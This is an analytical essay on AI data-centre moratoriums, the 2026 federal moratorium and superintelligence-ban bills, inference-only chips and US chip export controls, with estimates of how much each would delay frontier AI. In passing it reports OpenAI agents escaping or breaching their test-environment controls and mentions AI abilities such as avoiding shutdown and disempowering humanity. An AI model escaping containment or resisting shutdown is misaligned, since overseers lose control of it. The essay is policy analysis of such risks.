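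Texas froze data centre permits for eight weeks in 2026. Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa on 3 November, his office notified the regulator on the 13th, and permits were moving again by the 16th, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. In October, during the freeze, two advocacy groups found that an automated filing system was still clearing construction permits. The regulator then suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper forms.

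Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on 19 January, and laws passed in the spring would generally not take effect until September 2027. But she has also been reassuring businesses, telling CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers." The laws she wants would require union labour, end subsidies, protect households from higher bills and give communities a say over sites, but none of them concerns what the AI systems in the data centres can do.

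### Counties, cities and ballots

Most restrictions are local. By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, though *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and state legislators hesitant to follow New York. Oregon's Governor Tina Kotek first paused requests to use state land for data centres until July 2027. A planner in Morrow County, where Amazon has been expanding, doubted that any planned project there involved state land (OPB, *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*, 2026). Kotek later asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits as well, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium.

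The 41 ballot measures in November varied widely. Twenty-one were in Ohio, where some towns banned data centres above 25 megawatts and others banned them altogether. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists several others that were only advisory, and one in Wisconsin that requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Its 40 losses are good evidence that people dislike data centres, but they greatly overstate how much construction the votes stopped.

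Local bans can also be hard to undo. In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, approved a permanent ban that only another popular vote can lift. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that 88% voted for it. Being this hard to repeal would be a serious flaw in a national AI law, but in one suburb's ban it hardly matters to anyone except the residents and a few developers.

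### Counting the hours

Andy Masley is an independent writer who worries about catastrophic AI risk and is the best-known critic of popular claims about data centres. In an essay on how the two subjects relate, he cites an estimate by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year state ban on data centres would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley doesn't show the calculation, but he says its main assumption is that companies build none of the blocked data centres elsewhere.

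A few public figures and two guesses produce a number of about the same size. Narayanan may have reasoned quite differently.

1. The news site Forkast counts more than 700 data centres under construction in 38 states. An average state among those 38 therefore has about 2.6% of American construction.
2. The United States has 54% of the world's hyperscale (very large) data centres, by the Washington Examiner's figure. If its share of new construction is the same, the average state has about 1.4% of the world's.
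3. If 1.4% of a year's construction never happens, the world reaches any given amount of compute about 1.4% of a year late. That is roughly 124 hours, or five days.
4. Suppose compute accounts for half of AI progress and better algorithms and data account for the rest. The delay falls to 62 hours.
5. Suppose only a tenth of the shortfall reaches frontier work, because developers protect their most important projects and let customers wait. The delay is then about 6 hours.

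The last two steps are guesses, but without them the estimated delay is still only five days. The calculation also counts buildings instead of megawatts, so it understates the effect of a ban in a state with unusually large campuses. A ban in Texas could easily have several times the effect of one in the average state.

On the other hand, a pause in permits usually lets builders finish what they have started. The shortfall appears a year or more later, when the missing sites would have opened. By then, the state may have approved the waiting applications all at once. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen, whom Mesa quotes, were already writing about Abbott's "lame-duck-permitting push" in November. If a state clears its backlog quickly, a one-year pause reduces construction by much less than a year's worth.

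### Running models and training them

The fifth step relies on the difference between training, which produces a new model, and deployment, which means running a finished model for its users. The computing used in deployment is called inference. Masley thinks bans mostly affect deployment. He estimates that frontier training happens at about a dozen campuses, and he knows of no ban that has blocked one. Training sites mostly need power and empty land, so companies can put them far from anyone who would object, although xAI's Colossus in Memphis is an exception.

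If Masley is right, a ban makes AI slower and more expensive for ordinary people while the most capable models keep improving. He considers this a bad trade even for someone who wants AI to slow down, because people who rarely use current models have less idea of what is coming.

But the line between the two uses is less clear than it was a few years ago. Much of modern training consists of a model attempting practice tasks repeatedly, which is largely inference. Developers also use large numbers of AI agents to write code and run experiments. A shortage of machines for inference would slow this work too, and would cut the sales that pay for the next model. Developers can still choose which work to put first. A company that thinks it is close to a breakthrough will probably make customers wait, whereas one that is losing money may have to serve them first. The right figure for the fifth step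 could be well above a tenth.

The Texas pause probably came closest to affecting a frontier developer. One of the regulator's first approvals after the pause was an air permit for a gas-fired plant of about 750 megawatts. The plant will serve a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to build at Starbase. The pause delayed the permit by eight weeks at most, if at all, and may not have changed the data centre's opening date.

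### Where the data centres go instead

Narayanan's estimate doesn't account for rejected data centres being built elsewhere, an omission Masley calls pretty unrealistic. When one county rejects a data centre, others usually compete for it. As far as Masley can tell, the big AI companies mostly go somewhere else rather than fight local opposition. *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*, an economist's piece for the Manhattan Institute, calls a state's control over the technology largely an illusion for the same reason.

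The usual precedent is Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much energy and land. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge writes that computing capacity in the region kept growing regardless, and that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This shows that a small place can't hold back the capacity of its region. How much of the new building Singapore's pause caused is unclear, since Indonesia has more than 270 million people and would have needed data centres anyway.

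A ban that only moves a project still delays it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of where companies put data centres and found that the choice depends most on how soon a site can get power, ahead of energy prices and tax breaks. So a company that loses a site in New York will look for the fastest available connection instead of the cheapest. If Ohio has spare capacity, the ban delays one project by a few months. If every good site already has a queue, the displaced project pushes back another one, and total construction falls.

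A state ban on data centres does not delay a developer that is short of chips, so bans cause the most delay when power and sites are scarce everywhere. That is also when governors are under the most pressure to approve new data centres.

Pushing data centres elsewhere can also add risk. Purser warns that building will shift to places with weaker rules, and that Americans will lose the leverage that comes with having the machines in the United States. The Gulf states are eager to host them. Masley adds that frontier models need a few enormous, easily visible campuses, which helps anyone who wants to govern AI, and that any pressure to spread the machines among smaller buildings makes frontier training harder to monitor. A ban that starts at 50 megawatts does give developers a slight incentive to build at 49, but one state's threshold is unlikely to change how anyone trains a frontier model.

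### If several large states acted together

A data centre ban in one state would barely delay frontier AI development, but bans in several large states could delay it more. Such bans are a real possibility after the November elections. Hinojosa will govern Texas, Keisha Lance Bottoms won in Georgia after campaigning for a statewide pause, and a Virginia senator has proposed a three-year moratorium. Together, these states have a great many of the country's data centres.

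Two of the assumptions above change when more states adopt bans. Displaced projects have fewer places to go, and developers find it harder to protect frontier work by making customers wait. The table repeats the calculation for a group of states with half of American data centre construction, again assuming that compute accounts for half of progress.

| States banning for a year | Part of the shortfall that reaches frontier work | Delay if nothing moves | Delay if 80% moves |
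|---|---|---|---|
| One average state | A tenth | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| States with half of US construction | A tenth | 5 days | 1 day |
| States with half of US construction | Half | 25 days | 5 days |

Even in the most favourable case, the bans would delay AI by less than a month. That case requires several governors to maintain a ban for a full year while developers offer neighbouring states billions, and Abbott maintained his for only eight weeks.

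At the illustrative rate of 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic AI risk per month, the ten-hour delay from one state's ban lowers the risk by about 0.0014 points. If a better law would lower it by 2 points, the ban increases the risk overall once it makes that law more than about 0.07 percentage points less likely. The 25-day delay lowers the risk by about 0.08 points, so it would still reduce the risk overall if it made the better law 4 percentage points less likely.

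The best argument for the bans comes from the same calculation. If the campaign for a state ban made a good AI law one percentage point more likely, that would be worth about 15 times as much as the 10-hour delay. Whether to support a ban in a single state therefore depends almost entirely on its political effects, because the delay is too small to decide the question.

The bans also have economic costs. The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* lists lost investment, jobs and tax revenue. The country as a whole loses less than the state with the ban, because a project that moves to another state, such as Ohio, pays taxes there. The bans also affect other uses of data centres, such as banking and video streaming. AI made up only about a quarter of data centre work in 2025, by Purser's figure.

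### What the campaigns do to AI politics

So far there is little sign of a popular backlash against the bans. An October poll that Trapnell cites found 71% of Ohioans in favour of a temporary halt to construction. The more likely political harm is that data centre bans take the place of AI laws. Masley imagines one candidate who wants strict rules for AI companies and another who wants to ban data centres, and fears that voters would see the second as tougher. A politician who has passed a moratorium has already done something about AI, so anyone who then proposes a law on frontier models is asking for a second AI bill. Hinojosa's list of demands fits this worry, but Masley says he doesn't know whether the worry is right, and nobody seems to have measured whether bans displace AI laws.

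A reader of Purser's essay argued the opposite, that most successful movements unite people who start from different concerns, citing the campaign for more housing, in which libertarians work alongside socialists. Someone who comes to a meeting about electricity bills may listen to an argument about dangerous AI from a person who has taken the bills seriously.

How well this works depends partly on what opponents of data centres care about. Masley reads the polls as showing that they care mostly about data centres themselves. In a survey by the news site Heatmap, very few people who explained their opposition in their own words mentioned anything like catastrophic AI risk. Caulfield (2026), in *Note on Masley’s “I think the data center backlash*, largely agrees, and adds that the subject spreads because any reporter can make a local story of it and almost any group can attach its own cause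 to it. That should make it easier for a safety group to join in, but its concern will be one of many.

A safety group and residents who object to noise and diesel fumes can campaign together for a ban in one town, but they will want different things once the developer offers to move the data centre to the next county. The move would give the residents what they wanted, while the safety group would gain nothing unless the project shrank or stopped.

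### The dispute over honesty

Many campaigns against data centres make claims about water that Masley thinks are wrong or badly misleading. The Center for Earth Ethics' *New York Weighs Moratorium on New Data Centers*, for example, says that a single data centre uses as much water as a city of 50,000 people. Even if that is true of a very large site in a hot place, it is a poor description of data centres in general. Masley's own example is a famous headline which suggested that a data centre's water use had made people's taps run dry. The article was about the construction work, not the water used by the finished data centre.

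The claims about electricity are more mixed. Garimella (2026) concludes in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that data centres did not raise electricity bills through 2024, and lowered them in some places. But most of New York's queue formed in 2025 or later, so we can't tell from this finding how the current boom will affect bills.

Masley gives several reasons why people worried about AI should not use bad statistics to win allies. They are already asking the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so they need to get simple facts right. Listeners who catch them exaggerating about AI's water use will assume that they exaggerate about extinction too. Bad arguments also attract people who don't check arguments, and having many such members would harm a movement that has to make hard judgements under uncertainty. People who object to AI's water use also tend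 to believe that AI is useless, and it is hard to think of a chatbot as both a waste of water and a technology that might overpower governments.

Masley says he knows of no AI safety group that spreads these claims, and that nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them. He doesn't want to shun people who believe the claims, and would rather talk to them as intelligent friends who have got one question wrong.

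The case for working with these opponents still holds despite most of this, because coalition members don't have to repeat each other's statistics. Garimella reports that about 70% of people in both parties oppose data centres, and attributes this mostly to distrust and the small number of jobs, not to misinformation. He also notes that for the first time in twenty years ordinary people control something technology companies need, namely land and permits. People who fear catastrophe have very little leverage of their own. A safety campaigner might help a county commissioner with a data centre ban and ask for a clause about untested AI models in return. The county could probably never enforce the clause, but residents would hear the phrase "untested model" and might wonder what it meant.

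That would be badly designed regulation whose real purpose is publicity, and a campaigner ought to say so when asked. It is harder to decide whether to stay silent when an ally makes a false claim. If the main speaker at a rally says that AI is using up the county's water, a safety group there can keep quiet and share the blame when a journalist checks the claim, or it can correct the speaker and probably not be invited to the next rally. Masley's standard allows the group to attend, but it means the group should support a ban only for reasons it believes, and a delay of 5 to 10 hours is a poor reason.

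Masley says he would be badly wrong about all this if the local campaigns grew into a national moratorium, combined with export controls strict enough to stop China from catching up. He thinks that result might count as good governance of AI.

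## The federal data centre moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building AI data centres. Unlike a ban in New York, which a developer could avoid by building in Ohio, it would apply across the country. Sanders's office said the aim was to slow AI down and so give democracy a chance to catch up (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance in either house of Congress (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

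### What the bill would stop

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a site is an AI data centre if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the sponsors left undefined. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks (cabinets of servers) that can each take 20 kilowatts. Neighbouring sites with the same owner count as one, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting a campus into 19-megawatt pieces. Purser complained in Asterisk that many ordinary corporate and cloud data centres would also qualify. The definition is too broad for a measure against catastrophe, but it leaves frontier developers few obvious ways to avoid it.

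Under the bill, construction "may not commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. The state pauses on permits mostly let such projects continue. The bill also bars upgrades to existing data centres but doesn't define the term. If installing new chips in an existing building counts as an upgrade, American AI compute would stop growing almost at once. If only building work counts, developers could keep replacing old chips with faster ones.

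The halt would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that "ensure" everything in the table and expressly end the halt.

| What the later laws must ensure | Bearing on catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|
| Federal review and approval of AI products before release, including for threats to "the future of humanity" | Direct |
| Policies that prevent AI from displacing workers | None |
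| AI companies' wealth shared with the public | Slight, if it makes power less concentrated |
| New data centres don't raise consumers' bills | None |
| New data centres don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | None |
| Affected communities can approve or reject new data centres | Indirect, by slowing later building |
| No government subsidies for new data centres | Indirect, by making compute dearer |
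| Union jobs with strong labour standards | None |

Even the one condition that directly concerns catastrophe has a large gap. It requires approval only before a product is released, so a developer could build a dangerous model and use it for its own research without approval. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments in July had not been released.

Some of the other conditions are impossible to meet literally, since no law can ensure that AI displaces nobody. The conditions also wouldn't bind a later Congress, which could repeal the halt with an ordinary law. The bill's main effect would be that the industry, which now benefits when Congress does nothing, would need Congress to act during a halt.

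The sponsors' reasons are also mixed. The bill opens with ten quotations from, or facts about, powerful or expert people, and six of them concern jobs. Only the one from Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping us out at 10 to 20%, mentions extinction. The bill also quotes Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in favour of slowing down, although both said they would want other countries to slow down too.

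The Energy Secretary would have to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, among other things. The secretary would also have the power to inspect sites and demand documents. The reports would not have to include how many chips a site holds or what its owner trains on them, which are the facts a government would most need to supervise frontier AI. A safety group seeking an amendment could first ask for these two items to be added, since that should not require the bill's other supporters to give anything up.

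### The chip export clause

The bill also orders the Commerce Secretary to block exports of chips, and products containing them, for use in AI data centres or large-scale AI work in any country without laws comparable to those in the table. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, describes this as a way to protect humanity from existential risks and to protect workers and the environment. But the bill's test covers everything in the table, so the secretary might have to refuse chips to a country that licensed every frontier model but subsidised its data centres. Purser objected to using America's leverage over chips to promote labour and environmental priorities that other governments may not share.

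Probably no country would meet the whole test at first, so the clause would work as a near-total ban on exporting American AI hardware. This is bad design if the purpose is to reward countries that regulate AI well. It does make the halt more effective, though, because an American company that moved its next campus abroad would struggle to fill it with chips. (Whether such controls hold up over time, and what they do to the race with China, is a question about chip exports in general.)

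### How long a national halt would delay AI

Nobody seems to have published a detailed estimate of how much the bill would delay frontier AI. A LessWrong post written just before the bill appeared includes a guess, without a calculation, that a full year's freeze might cause a delay of a few months, since developers would keep their existing data centres and spend their money on getting more out of them.

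*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models agreements to pause AI. It assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of research. At that rate, compute quadruples in a year, so research speed doubles. These figures describe an illustrative scenario. Gan didn't apply them to a construction halt, but it is simple to do so.

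1. Call a month of research at today's speed one unit. If compute stays frozen for a year, developers complete 12 units.
2. Without the freeze, their speed would rise from one unit a month to two over the year, and they would complete about 17.
3. They would have completed the first 12 after about 9.1 months. When the freeze ends, they are therefore about 2.9 months behind.

So the guess of a few months looks reasonable, at least for the delay when the halt ends. After that, the delay can grow or shrink, depending on how fast developers rebuild.

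| What happens after a one-year halt | Delay when it ends | Delay a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows at its old rate from the frozen level | 2.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Developers make up all the missing compute at once | 2.9 months | 1.4 months |

In the first case, developers stay a full year behind in compute, and the delay keeps growing towards 12 months. The second case is an extreme version of overhang.

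If half the missing compute is built abroad, the delay when the halt ends falls to about 1.2 months. If all compute stays frozen but developers raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers, the delay falls to about 1.4 months.

At an illustrative rate of 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic AI risk per month, the 2.9-month delay at the end of a one-year halt would reduce the risk by about 0.3 points, far more than any single state's ban could. But if the bill has a 1% chance of passing, the expected delay is about 21 hours, so its political effects matter most here too.

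A rule aimed at research could also cause more delay and do less harm. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting work on capabilities to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that some people expect once AI does most AI research. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities work. By Gan's rule, cutting that to 15% would halve research speed immediately, whereas a construction halt only prevents it from rising. The spare machines could serve customers or run safety experiments. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

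### Overhang, step by step

Overhang is the reason why the second row of the table ends so much lower than the first. It would build up like this:

1. Construction stops, but researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models on the machines they already have.
2. Whatever the halt doesn't cover piles up. Chipmakers may store finished chips, power companies may complete new plants, and investors hold on to their money.
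3. When the halt ends, developers install the chips quickly and use the better methods on all of them.
4. Models then improve faster than they would have if there had been no halt, and researchers have less time to study each generation before the next arrives.

With Gan's numbers, a sudden fourfold rise in compute would double the speed of research. A dangerous model would still arrive later than without the halt, but the last stage of research before it would be shorter. This is a bad trade for someone who thinks safety research is most useful in that last stage.

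The jump would probably be smaller than that. With American data centres closed to new chips and most exports blocked, manufacturers would have few buyers and would presumably make fewer chips. Developers would also need time to finish their buildings. The new research methods are harder to prevent, because they take up no storage space and keep their value until they are used.

Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that there is little or no compute overhang today. In his view, researchers have made the necessary breakthroughs about as early as the available hardware allowed, so developers are always waiting for more machines. This slows progress, which in principle gives people time to deal with the risks of each step, and governments only have to watch a few companies with enormous data centres. Leicht considers this situation lucky and doesn't want to risk replacing it with an unknown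 one.

He doesn't measure the overhang, but his description fits an industry in which companies compete for chips and power. That description supports both sides, however. If hardware is what holds AI back, halting new hardware would slow it fairly effectively, but a sudden release of hardware afterwards would be dangerous for the same reason. The bill has no provision for letting construction resume gradually, which could have dealt with this danger.

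### Why Leicht thinks half a pause is worse than none

Leicht wrote his essay roughly a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill. Unlike most critics of the bill, he tries to persuade people who care only about catastrophic AI risk.

Leicht first argues that a halt could pass only with a coalition of people worried about jobs, the environment, concentrated wealth and much else. Nearly all of these causes have more voters and bigger lobbies than catastrophic AI risk does, so when the coalition has to compromise, it will drop what only the safety advocates want. He expects, for instance, a pause without the export ban, or limits on releasing models but not on developing them internally.

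Timing makes this worse, because the politicians involved want an achievement before the presidential primaries and a treaty with dozens of governments would take years. Leicht thinks they would pass the domestic halt, campaign on it, and add a "pinky promise" to deal with the hard questions later.

He then argues that a domestic halt alone would do harm. Compute, money and talent would move to other countries, beyond the reach of American voters, and the people in charge would have learned to avoid places where the public can stop them. A single country that refused to join a treaty could become the new centre of AI development. Leicht thinks a watered-down pause increases the danger, unlike a watered-down climate law, which still reduces emissions a little.

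The first part of this argument is the strongest, and the bill supports it. The sponsors left internal models out of the review condition before anyone had bargained over it. If the halt passed, AI companies that wanted it lifted would probably accept union wages and electricity costs more readily than a regulator that could reject their products.

Whether a domestic halt is worse than nothing depends on how much compute moves abroad and how quickly. In the calculation above, a halt that sends half the missing compute abroad still delays the frontier by about 1.2 months, which reduces risk by 0.12 points at the illustrative rate. Leicht is right only if the move adds more risk than that. It might, if it handed the lead to a government that cared less about safety. But in the first year or two, much of the foreign compute would probably belong to American companies, which Congress could still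 regulate. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* mentions that OpenAI was already planning a gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Leicht's argument would get stronger the longer a domestic halt lasted, and this one could last indefinitely.

### Whether a radical bill helps moderate ones

Many supporters never expected the bill to pass. They hope it will make milder proposals look reasonable by comparison, which political scientists call the radical flank effect. For example, a company that opposes safety testing might accept it if the alternative were a ban on new data centres.

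Leicht accepts that this sometimes happens but thinks it fails here, because it requires moderates who share the radicals' goal but prefer gentler means, and he could find none. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill's premise within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Other moderates were working on different problems. Leicht predicted that condemning the moratorium would become an easy way for politicians to show that they weren't against technology. If moderates borrowed anything from the bill, he expected them to take its popular worries about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

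Events since then have gone partly against Leicht, as people who look very like the moderates he couldn't find in March have come forward. On 3 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. This is weak regulation, but it addresses AI that misbehaves rather than jobs. That month Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks when models reach certain capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026).

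The midterms don't show politicians abandoning moratoriums either. Krueger points out that Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, called for a moratorium on data centres and won a difficult race. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda "on day one".

The March bill doesn't deserve much credit for the September proposals. In the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached the controls of their test environment, and within days more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers called for an international capacity to pace AI development. Those events explain the proposals much more simply than a bill that had made no progress. State politicians were also responding to anger about electricity and land. Leicht was probably wrong that no moderates would come forward,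 but nobody has shown that the radical bill prompted them to.

### What supporters say for it

Sanders defends the bill by arguing that Congress needs time. As Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, he told journalists he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes already under way. The sponsors also say that the export ban would stop a global race. Both arguments depend on Congress using the time well.

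According to Understanding AI, one experienced forecaster gave the bill a "less than zero" chance of passing, but it could still bring together groups that rarely cooperate, which is the better argument for supporting it. A halt would give residents who oppose a local data centre a reprieve, and it would give unions, child safety campaigners and people worried about catastrophe leverage over the laws needed to end it.

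AI safety campaigners need more supporters. The largest AI safety protest in American history, held in San Francisco four days before the bill appeared, drew 200 people, compared with about 25 at earlier protests. In September 2025, hundreds of people went to a planning meeting about a single data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. Even some Republicans showed interest in the bill. Senator Josh Hawley said of the moratorium proposal, "What they're getting at there is the real concern people have."

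But the two groups often dislike each other's ideas. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labour, says Sanders's talk of human survival alienates some people on the labour left, where many think AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. At a joint protest in Britain in February, a programmer worried about extinction found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and felt he was supporting a general campaign against big technology companies. The two groups have also backed rival candidates in Democratic primaries.

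Purser seems right that messaging bills have only indirect effects. She thought this one could mark AI safety as a left-wing cause just when it needed Republican support, or push both parties to think harder about the subject. One of her readers hoped the bill's next version would contain better ideas. In September, Sanders did propose something much closer to what safety campaigners want.

### A ban on superintelligence

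Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the later proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The new proposal corrects several faults of the first. It restricts the development of dangerous AI, including inside companies, and not just data centres. It would also pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Lifting the pause would not depend on conditions about unions or electricity. The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as avoiding shutdown. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death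 penalty".

The sponsors also have a good answer to anyone who calls this extreme, which is that the bill would turn AI companies' own promises into a legal duty. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if its technology got ahead of its ability to operate safely, along with similar promises from Meta and Anthropic.

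The definition of superintelligence needs more work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably qualify. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. A law with this definition could require the new agency to destroy products that people already use every day. The press release uses a narrower definition, under which a system must "surpass" human intelligence. The summary also has an alternative test, which is whether an AI could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That test is much closer to the danger, but inspectors would find it hard to apply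 before it was too late.

The pause would also leave a different form of the overhang problem. The March bill stops the growth of compute and lets training continue, while the September bill stops advanced training but, as described, lets companies keep building data centres. Gan's paper studies this kind of pause. In its example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If both countries pause for two years while their compute keeps growing, a follower that then cheats can catch up in 5.7 months because it has many more machines. Each side has less time to notice cheating and respond, so it must spend more on monitoring.

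In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. If both countries also do extra safety research that each can verify, it lasts 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8 months. These numbers come from assumed payoffs, but the direction of the effects is plausible. It suggests that anyone who wants a long pause in training should also want a limit on compute.

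At first, the United States would pause alone. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but no law can guarantee them. A new cabinet-level agency could easily need a year to hire staff and write rules, about as long as Gan's follower needs to catch up. A president who disliked the law could instead appoint someone to write weak rules quickly and end the pause.

### Chips that can't train

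Krueger's "hardwired pause" aims to restrict both training and compute by replacing training chips with inference-only chips that run approved models. People could still use AI at work, but anyone who stole or smuggled the chips couldn't use them to build a better model. Governments would also replace existing chips to make secret projects much harder.

Chips are a better target than buildings because so few companies can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips probably come from only two or three plants. The plan would also avoid a serious drawback of other pauses. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if governments don't trust the monitoring of ordinary chips, they may have to switch the chips off and let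 foreign inspectors confirm it, so they would lose the use of existing models as well.

Inference-only chips may not be ready soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that they were one to four years away and rated their feasibility as medium. Some current inference chips could easily be adapted for training, so designers would have to make the new ones deliberately bad at training. Some buyers would work hard to get round those limits.

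If Krueger is right that governments could find 99.9% of existing chips, a thousandth would stay hidden. By Gan's rule, a secret project with a thousandth of today's research compute would move at about 3% of today's speed, or roughly 12 days' progress in a year. If governments missed a tenth of the chips, it would move at about 32% of today's speed. Better algorithms would gradually make hidden chips more useful. *Is a pause enforceable*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a paper on catching illegal training, suggests that every such policy may fail once training runs become too small to detect.

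A complete stop to training would also affect safety work, because researchers train models to test their methods, and a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in an approved model may have to retrain it. Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* against relying mainly on checks that companies are only running models, not training them. Checking training is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. The hardwired plan also gives somebody the power to decide which models the world's chips will run, which again raises the worry about who ends up in control.

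Until the new chips exist, a ban on making training chips would leave manufacturers with few AI chips to sell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback, in case governments can't monitor production or prevent smuggling. This broader ban would be crude and would hurt many people who only want to use AI. But AI chips typically last only a few years, so the world's supply of compute would soon begin to shrink.

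## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has limited who can buy AI chips, but not how many the world makes. Officials adopted these export controls mainly to keep China from gaining a military advantage. Catastrophic AI risk had little to do with the decision, but many people who worry about that risk support the controls. The controls also show the effects of a crude rule that slows some developers but not their rivals.

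### How the controls work

A company needs a licence to sell China a chip that exceeds performance limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. For years BIS reviewed applications with a "presumption of denial", so exporters could expect a refusal. The United States also restricts exports of what China needs to make its own chips, including advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data.

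The rules have changed often, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | What the US government did | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Changed the performance limits and closed loopholes | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world | Tighter |
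| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began considering sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets it apply to sell its H200 chip to China, provided that the sales don't delay any American order, China's total doesn't exceed half of what American customers receive, and an independent American laboratory tests samples.

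Until the November rule, a Chinese company could generally rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't legally import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because officials think chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

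### Thresholds, smugglers and reversals

Chip designers can respond to a performance limit by making chips that fall just under it. Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with the rules on China, and by April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and models. Epoch puts their combined computing power at about that of 220,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2022. Regulators knew about the problem, and the October 2023 rules made exporters notify BIS before selling certain chips just below the limit, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported at the time.

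Announcing a control also gives buyers time to stock up. Chinese companies acquired more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 restriction took effect, enough for one to two million AI chips, according to Epoch AI.

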